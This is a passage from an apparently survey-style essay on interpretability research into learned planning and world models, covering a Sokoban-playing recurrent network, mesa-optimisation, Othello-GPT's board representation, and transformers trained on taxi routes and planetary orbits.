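Their main argument concerns where the work of finding good actions takes place. Suppose training has a budget of *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. It can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a procedure that does *x* bits of search whenever the network runs, and the rest on tuning responses to *N* situations. If every situation needs a completely different response, the optimisation behind each one is

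(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

If it takes 1,000 bits of training to learn a search that contributes ten bits at run time, the better use of those 1,000 bits depends on the number of situations. Tuning heuristics directly would contribute 100 bits to each of 10 situations, which is better than search, but only one bit to each of 1,000 situations, which is worse. Sokoban levels have much in common, so *N* is smaller than the number of levels, but by this argument search is still better when the levels are varied enough.

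The table lists the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues discuss and how well Sokoban meets them.

| Condition | Why it favours search | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks with branching choices | Search can work out an answer to a new case | Met |
| A general strategy that covers many cases | A search procedure is more compact than a list of answers | Met |
| A bias towards simple solutions | It favours compact procedures | Met; the network uses the same weights at every square |
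| Capacity for many kinds of computation | Training has more procedures to choose from | Partly met; the network is flexible but small |
| Memory | The network can continue an unfinished computation | Met |
| Little pressure to compute quickly | Search takes time | Mixed; some computation is free, but waiting costs reward |
| A path of gradual improvements | Gradient descent must be able to reach the search procedure | Unknown in advance |
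| Humans to predict | Modelling people who plan may require similar machinery | Not met |

Most of the conditions point towards search, but they have no thresholds, so they don't give a firm prediction for Sokoban. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Developers of many models at the time used far more computation to train them than to run them, which Hubinger and colleagues thought favoured finely tuned heuristics.

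### Signs of planning in the agent's behaviour

Guez and colleagues' best-performing network is called a DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three recurrent layers, whose activations persist and feed into later computation. Each layer has 32 channels laid out on the same grid as the level. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, so information passes through nine layers in total. The activations then carry over to the next move.

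After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a ResNet, a large network without memory, and 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. The DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. When the researchers made it wait up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network that did not preserve the grid layout gained nothing from waiting.

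Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour such as generalising to new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. They asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should fail to count as planning just because of its mechanism. But the mechanism matters for predicting what the agent will do out of distribution. A network of heuristics could also benefit from extra time, for instance because information could spread farther across the grid.

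Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found that it had learned to give itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles began in the first five steps, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of them. When the team replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then took the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of cases. Waiting helped especially in levels where pushing a box onto a target early is a mistake.

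These results make it likely that the agent uses the time to improve its decisions, but they don't show how. The amount of waiting a level required did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This is only weak evidence against search, since the network might search in a very different way from A\*.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues examined the internals of another DRC that they had trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses actions under their influence.

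To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations. Some probes predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square again and, if so, from which direction. Others predicted whether it would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did much better than others trained on the picture of the level, which suggests that the network had computed this information. When they drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

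The routes also improved with time. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through the stack. Over those passes, the probes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. In some levels, the arrows first traced an impossible route and then changed to one that worked. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are less convincing than the evidence that it forms them, because a sequence of heuristics might correct an early mistake without comparing the consequences of two routes.

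To test whether plans influence action, the team built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a vector that directed the agent or the box towards the long route, until it had made that move. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long route. As a control, the team used vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

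| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often in most conditions, so just disturbing the short route was sometimes enough, though their success varied greatly from probe to probe. The trained vectors did better in every condition, and the gap was clearest for boxes in layer 3. The researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. This is good evidence that the directions found by the probes are part of a plan the agent uses.

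Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps. The copies whose activations predicted future moves well were also the ones that benefited from waiting. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about plans but were more cautious about search. They called their probe evidence conclusive for a plan that causes the agent's actions but very slight for search, because they had found no competing plans represented at the same time and nothing that assigned values to plans. When they also considered the agent's behaviour, they thought the evidence strongly suggested search, although they could not rule out heuristics that work over several steps.

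### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then looked for the procedure in the weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, they inspected all 96 channels in the DRC from the 2024 paper and classed 59 as *path channels*, which represent future movements. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network can therefore store two different directions for a square that boxes will cross at different times.

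To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased the channels' memory at one step. They replaced the activations with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with a blank memory. This reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The 10.5% drop suggests that the non-path channels also hold something useful, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of them.

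The network builds its plan with *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how an activation in one channel affects nearby squares in another. Kernels at the input start pieces of the plan next to boxes and targets. Others extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernel for "right" activates the next square to the right, so it encodes where a push to the right will take a box. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route normally continues straight until something blocks it. Other kernels make the directions at a square inhibit each other, so the strongest suppresses the rest. When the researchers set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes remained active.

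Negative activations at walls stop a route and can also erase it. The following example uses invented numbers and much simpler rules than the network's. A box stands on square A. To its right are squares B and C, then a wall, and there are also walls above B and C. The box can reach the target only by going up from A to D, up again to E, then right to F and on to the target. The player has room to make all these pushes.

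At first, the activation for pushing the box right from A is 0.3, and the activation for pushing it up is 0.2. The network extends the route to the right first because its activation is higher. Each pass copies that activation to the next square until the route reaches the wall, where the value is −1. Each later pass carries the negative value back one square and adds it to the activation there.

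| Pass | Right at A | Right at B | Right at C | Right at the wall | Up at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1 | 0.2 |

By pass 7, "up" is stronger than "right" at A. Meanwhile, the backward extension from the target has activated "right" at F and E, then "up" at D. The two pieces now form a complete route: up from A and D, then right from E and F.

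Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of pruning in a 20×20 level. The plan ran into a wall, the negative activation travelled back to an earlier junction, and another branch took over. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then tried the same edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team suggests that short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without those cases.

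The mechanism also explains a failure on large levels. The DRC's final layers accept only 10×10 grids, so the researchers replaced them with a simple probe that reads the next move from the activations. This let the network play larger levels, but on a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. They reasoned that training on small grids had made the kernels too weak to carry a plan farther. When they multiplied the kernels that maintain the recurrent activations by 1.2, the agent solved the level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. The repair is strong evidence for their account of the kernels, because they used that account to decide what to change.

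Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also had the competition between directions, so the solution is stable for this architecture and game. Convolution may well encourage it, because it applies the same local rule at every square. In the original network, the competition between directions had appeared by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

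Together, these findings refute the expectation that model-free training would produce only reactive heuristics here, and confirm the hypothesis of Guez and colleagues that a network can learn to plan without being given a planning procedure. They also fit the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, but one success can't show which conditions mattered. Memory may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban.

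Heuristics still explain part of the agent's behavior. In the 2024 paper, the benefit of waiting appeared mostly within the first 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network learned better heuristics for those levels. Moving the agent by one square can change its plan for no apparent reason, and the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

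### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their network is conclusive evidence that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, because it plans internally and has a learned value function. The evidence that it plans is much stronger than the evidence that it has its own objective.

The network extends possible routes, predicts where pushes will take a box, abandons routes that hit obstacles and benefits from more time. This can reasonably be called search, but it is a search over routes for individual boxes. A conventional planner would compare how the whole board would look after different series of pushes, and the network has no unified representation of such future boards. Whether its procedure counts as search therefore depends partly on how similar to a conventional planner it has to be.

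The team cites path length as evidence that the learned objective differs from the reward. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the path channels seem to contain no such penalty. In one test, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for a box into the network's activations, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When they changed the longer route to be three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

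This shows that the network selects routes by a rule that ignores their length, but it leaves open whether the network has a different goal from the intended one. In normal play, routes grow by about one square at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and the agent takes the route that the reward favours. An agent with the intended goal could use the same rule, and it would make the same mistake if someone wrote half-finished routes into its activations.

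A better test would copy the design of the cheese mazes. Researchers could train a DRC on levels whose targets are always near the top-right corner, then move the targets elsewhere. If the network still started its backward routes from empty squares in the corner and pushed boxes there, it would be planning toward a goal that the reward did not specify. The kernels that start plans at targets would be an obvious place to look for the cause.

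The claims about a value function have also changed. In 2024, the team could not find values for individual plans. The 2025 paper claimed a value function in its title, on the grounds that the path activations spread evidence for or against a route along its length and determine which route the network chooses. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Its abstract claims only part of a transition model (a model of how actions change positions) and does not mention a value function. The slides for the conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe "sort of a value function" but still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

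The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates future reward, but the path-channel experiments show activations selecting between routes. Training required the network to have a separate output that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but that would give a single estimate for the current plan and no way to compare alternatives.

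Chess provides related evidence from a much larger network. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a transformer with 109 million weights. The full program adds a tree search, but they examined the network alone and found evidence that it looks a few moves ahead. This result is narrower than the Sokoban one because it does not establish that the network forms and revises whole plans. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the network also had examples of search results to learn from, because a tree search chose the moves in Leela's training games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of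 chess neural networks* (2025) continued the work on the same network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override Leela's look-ahead, which would mean that finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict its move.

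## The Othello model and whether it tracks the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far, each given as the name of a square. Unlike the maze and Sokoban agents, which received a picture of their whole world at every step, Othello-GPT received no picture of the board, no rules and no sign that the squares form a board.

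Some critics of language models would expect such a network to learn *surface statistics*, a long list of correlations between tokens that doesn't reflect the process behind them. Li and colleagues trace this concern to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, among others. The opposing view is that a network can't keep predicting well without tracking the state of whatever produces the data. In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess games, and the models predicted legal moves so reliably that they seemed to track the board, but nobody had looked inside them for a representation of it. Both views are about sequence models in general, so neither gives a precise prediction for Othello, but they differ on what should be inside the network, because surface statistics require no record of the board.

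### Why Othello makes a good test

Othello is a game for two players on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose B4 and C4 hold white discs, D4 holds a black one, and A4 and E4 are empty. If it were white's turn, white could play E4 and trap D4 between C4 and E4. But it is black's turn, and black plays A4, which traps B4 and C4 between A4 and D4 and turns them black. Black's move at one end of the row means white can no longer use the row to play E4 at the other end.

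The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board. It doesn't show their colours, which may have changed many times, and the legal moves depend on the colours. Someone who had only the list would have to replay the game. A short program can do this, so researchers can compare what they find in the network with the true board after every move. (In the hidden processes of a later section, even a perfect observer can only estimate the state.)

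### Reading and editing the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to learn. On new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

To test whether the Othello model had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, which rules out memorising whole games, though the model could still have relied on subtler correlations.

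They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others were small networks with one hidden layer. The table shows the range of error rates across the eight layers, including those for a copy of the model trained on expert games.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 23.6–24.3% | 20.4–23.1% |
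| Non-linear | 25.4–26.4% | 9.4–12.8% | 1.7–11.3% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, but the non-linear probes did far better on the trained networks. When applied after the seventh layer, the non-linear probes had an error rate of 26.2% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the one trained on random games. If these probes had been computing the board from the moves, they should have done well on the untrained network too. But training might have made the moves easier for a probe to use, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the network or the probe computes the board.

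The stronger evidence comes from editing the network's representation of the board, much as the maze researchers wrote a false cheese position into their network. Li and colleagues chose a square and, without changing the weights, used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe classified the square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out.

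Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, scored against the altered board. In another 1,000 cases, which used altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. If the network had learned only correlations between moves, there would be no reason to expect this result, since no legal sequence of moves leads to those boards. The edits refute the view that the network trained on random games learned only surface statistics.

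The edits worked best when the researchers repeated them from the fourth layer onwards. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper that several layers write parts of the board on and several layers read from. Editing one layer still had some effect, but full control may require changing what several layers write.

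The copy trained on expert games represented the board less accurately, and its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Li and colleagues also edited each network's representation of the board one square at a time to see which squares affected its most probable move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many more squares mattered in the network trained on expert games, as expected if it was predicting which legal move an expert would choose.

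### Mine and yours

The network used the state of the board, but linear probes could not recover it. This seemed to count against the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to compute any feature the network uses from its activations with a linear formula. The architecture gives the hypothesis some support, because each layer starts by multiplying its input by weights and so can pick out a linearly represented feature immediately.

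According to Neel Nanda, two researchers had already disagreed about how the model represented the board. Chris Olah, who helped found this line of research, had predicted on record that the representation was linear and that the non-linear probe was doing extra computation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was non-linear.

Nanda found a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 when it was black's turn, and to the reverse when it was white's turn. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes to tell "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white, where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, slightly better than the non-linear probes had managed with black and white.

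A small example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one activation, *h*, is +1 when an occupied square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Suppose also that a second activation, *t*, is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| To move | Disc | *t* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 |

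A probe for "mine" only has to read *h*. A linear probe for "black" needs numbers *u*, *v* and *b* that make *uh* + *vt* + *b* positive in the first and third rows and negative in the other two. Adding the expression's values in the first and third rows cancels *h* and *t* and leaves 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. Doing the same for the second and fourth rows shows that *b* must be negative, so no linear probe can work, however much data it trains on. A non-linear probe can use |*h* + *t*| − 1, which is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one, and a network with one hidden layer can compute this easily.

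The example also explains the roughly 75% accuracy of the linear black/white probes. About half the squares are empty in an average position. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5).

Nanda and colleagues then repeated the editing experiment without gradient descent. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. They could also erase discs by adding the "empty" vector. The network therefore uses the directions the probe found.

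This confirmed Olah's prediction and the linear representation hypothesis for this network. The test was fair because an informed researcher expected the opposite. But the hypothesis is hard to refute if researchers can choose the feature after seeing the data. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which the law of gravity uses. To make a firm prediction, researchers have to name the feature in advance, or at least show by an intervention that the network uses it in that form.

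A successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses the information, and this case shows that negative results also need caution. A probe can fail to find information that the network has because the researcher looked for it in the wrong terms. A person would naturally label the discs black and white, but a network that has to predict moves for both players can apply the same rules on every turn if it stores which discs belong to the player about to move.

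### A board computed by local rules

Empty squares are the easiest part of the board for the network to compute. Attention in the first layer copies information about each earlier move to the current position, after which a linear probe can identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy. Computing the discs' colours takes several more layers. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" vector for one of these discs, the network's predictions largely shifted to match a board where that disc had kept its old colour, averaging 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the intervention.

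Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network works out the colours using many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This gives the right answer in the row described earlier, where black has just played A4, white is about to move, and all three discs now belong to white's opponent. But the rule checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not what colour they were. If B4 had already been black, A4 would have flipped nothing along the row and C4 might still be white. Later layers usually correct the rule's mistakes, though the network then takes longer to settle on the right colours.

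The network gets from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. An Othello board has 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square next to two of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own beyond them. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. When they ablated the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, so no single neuron matters much. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are almost never legal early in the game. The team could not rule out that the network also uses a more compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only these rules.

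Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, whereas removing them made its predictions much worse.

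They also ablated the neurons that respond to one pattern and measured the effect on the probability of the move that pattern makes legal. Outside the central squares, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees predict, but in most cases something else in the network kept the move fairly probable.

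### Whether local rules count against a world model

Othello-GPT can have a world model, and not just surface statistics, even if it relies on a bag of rules, because the definition of a world model doesn't depend on how the network computes the state. The edits showed that the network has a representation of the board and uses it, and the local rules explain how the network computes that representation.

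A better version of the objection is that a patchwork of rules won't generalise as a proper algorithm would. In the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one commenter doubted that this contrast makes sense for a machine that does many things at once. A circuit that adds two numbers quickly consists of many simple logical operations, none of which looks like an algorithm. A program that uses a few loops to check for legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when it runs. If they all ran in parallel, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules.

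Another commenter argued that the architecture leaves the transformer few alternatives. Replaying the game takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. It can't start from the completed board after the previous move, because it computes that board in a late layer, and the early layers at the next position can't access the result. It has to work from partial results, so applying rules that are usually right and correcting errors later may be close to the best it can do.

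The short-description test seems the right one. If the A4 rule has counterparts for every square and direction, the network has learned the flipping rule and stores a separate copy for each place it applies. If some counterparts are missing, the network should fail on unusual games. The existing evidence favours fairly complete coverage. The copy of the network trained without games opening with C5 still computed what it needed to predict legal moves in such games, and the edits on unreachable boards show that the rules that turn the board into moves also work far from the training data. Nobody has yet compared the rules square by square, although the decision trees would make this possible for about half of layer 5.

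If the network first computes the board and then the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 this order is sometimes reversed, and more often towards the end of the game. This remained true when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only those needed to make the legal moves legal. The network may have a shortcut when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But edits to its internal board after move 30 worked almost as reliably as earlier ones, so it still tracks and uses the board, though probably not as its only way of finding legal moves.

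### Other networks and later tests

Most of these results come from one set of weights. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. When trained on only 2,000 games, models that started from random weights had error rates from 35.6% to 73.6%. Prior training on ordinary language often made the models worse. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% even after training on the full data.

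They then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. When they used paired examples to find the map, the similarity between GPT-2 and BART on random games was 93.1%. They considered this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That is hard to accept, because the versions they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games the two models' top moves were illegal 26.8% and 31.7% of the time. Such error-prone models may resemble each other because both register the move number and the occupied squares. Without editing the activations, the researchers can't show from this similarity that the models share an accurate board or use one.

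Separate probes treat "mine on A4" and "mine on B4" as unrelated facts, although they share a colour label. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built probes that treat squares and colours as separate concepts, and found structure shared across the individual directions. This suggests the board is more like one organised representation, even if many local rules compute it.

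Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked how well the network represents the rules. They sorted illegal moves into those onto an occupied square, those that trap no disc, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and the types of illegal move from one another. The total probability that the network gave to illegal moves grew during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the most probable move.

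Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Since they didn't edit the activations, it's unclear whether the network uses the difference their probes found between legal and illegal moves.

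### Whether an agent trained to win would keep the board

Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, while the maze and Sokoban agents learned from reward. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that this difference should affect how much of the board a network keeps, because an agent trained on reward needs to model the world only as far as this helps it win. In a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move, the best agent would press the button and learn nothing about discs. Chess endgame tables similarly allow perfect play without containing any concept of chess. A predictor of random legal moves, by contrast, eventually needs the colour of nearly every disc. The commenter therefore expected an agent at the limit of training to have dropped whatever parts of the board don't affect its reward, even if someone had built a full board into it at the start.

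Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, replied that real training stops well before any such limit, and that what a network contains at that point depends on the inductive biases of its training, which results about perfect agents don't reveal. The commenter agreed that large general models would probably keep much of what they had learned, but expected smaller models distilled from them for a single task to lose more.

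The commenter cited the weaker board in the network trained on expert games. This is a poor test because that network also learned by prediction, not reward, and it trained on about 112,000 games, nearly 180 times fewer than the other network. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that the shortage of data matters a great deal. Their GPT-2 without language training had an error rate of 13.6% after 200,000 random games, but only 5.6% after a smaller number of expert games. They measured each error rate on new games of the same kind as the training games, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, these results are no evidence that learning from expert games makes a network worse at the rules than learning from a similar number of random games.

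Some evidence suggests that predictors drop irrelevant details too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models trained on Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers concluded that the models often recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal next. This supports the commenter's general principle, that a network keeps the distinctions its objective requires, but weakens the contrast between predictors and agents.

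To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same transformer on the same number of games, one to predict legal moves and the other to win. They could then probe both models for discs that can no longer affect who wins but still affect which moves are legal. If the commenter is right, the model trained to predict legal moves should represent these discs more accurately.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

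The Othello result does not show that accurate prediction always requires a model of the underlying state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and a move is legal if its column has room. When the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without recording anything about the board.

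If two states differ, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them, but that sequence may be long. Checking only the next move can therefore miss large errors. Vafa and colleagues built two tests that compare longer continuations. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether it allows different ones when the states differ.

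The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all of the predicted turns were valid, the models usually found the shortest route, and a probe could apparently read the taxi's location from their activations. But the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' navigation also broke down when they were forced to take detours.

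On Othello, the network trained on random games passed these tests, but the one trained on expert games did not. According to Cao and colleagues, the second network could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Shortcuts fail in odd positions, which are common in random games but much rarer in expert games and sensible taxi routes. A network can therefore predict expert games and sensible routes well with a state that is only roughly right. The claim that good prediction requires tracking the state needs revising, because it depends on how varied the training data are.

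In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then briefly trained it further to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them: *F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*². But the forces it predicted were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its outputs, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance.

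They used a similar method on Othello. They randomly labeled each board 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether it treated games alike when they reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of one that had never trained on the game. A second measure tested whether the network treated different boards differently. The trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one scored 0.843.

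This result can be consistent with the board edits because the two methods test different things. The edits test what the network already uses to predict moves, while further training tests what it learns next. Gradient descent may not use the network's representation of the board even if it has one. A random label for a whole board is also an odd thing to learn from 64 separate squares. The scores are still informative, because across the kinds of network tested, those that did better on these measures also more readily learned facts that are more natural than random labels, such as which colour has more discs.

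Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the planetary model failed for specific, fixable reasons. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The tokens' vectors were random at the start of training, so neighbouring positions were initially no more related than distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly compute the distances that gravity depends on.

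Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the models learned to handle their own small errors. These models still did not learn Newton's mechanics when given 100 past positions. Probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. They call this a Keplerian model, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. When they limited the network to the last two positions, probes recovered the forces better, with an *R*² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the shape of the orbit.

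The mathematics makes this reversal unsurprising. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

**r**<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2**r**<sub>now</sub> − **r**<sub>previous</sub> + **a** Δ*t*²

where **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions needs **a**, or something equivalent, to predict accurately. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it, and in these experiments that gave better long-range predictions. Someone who expected Newton's laws from the low loss alone had overlooked a second solution that fits the data at least as well. But the evidence for both models comes from linear probes without interventions, so it doesn't yet show that the networks use either the forces or the ellipses.

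Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the original kind of tokens but trained their transformer to predict a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. The orbits it generated became more accurate, even though the part that outputs angular momentum played no role in generating them. In other variants, better estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better long-range forecasts.

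## Modular addition: the algorithm recovered from the weights

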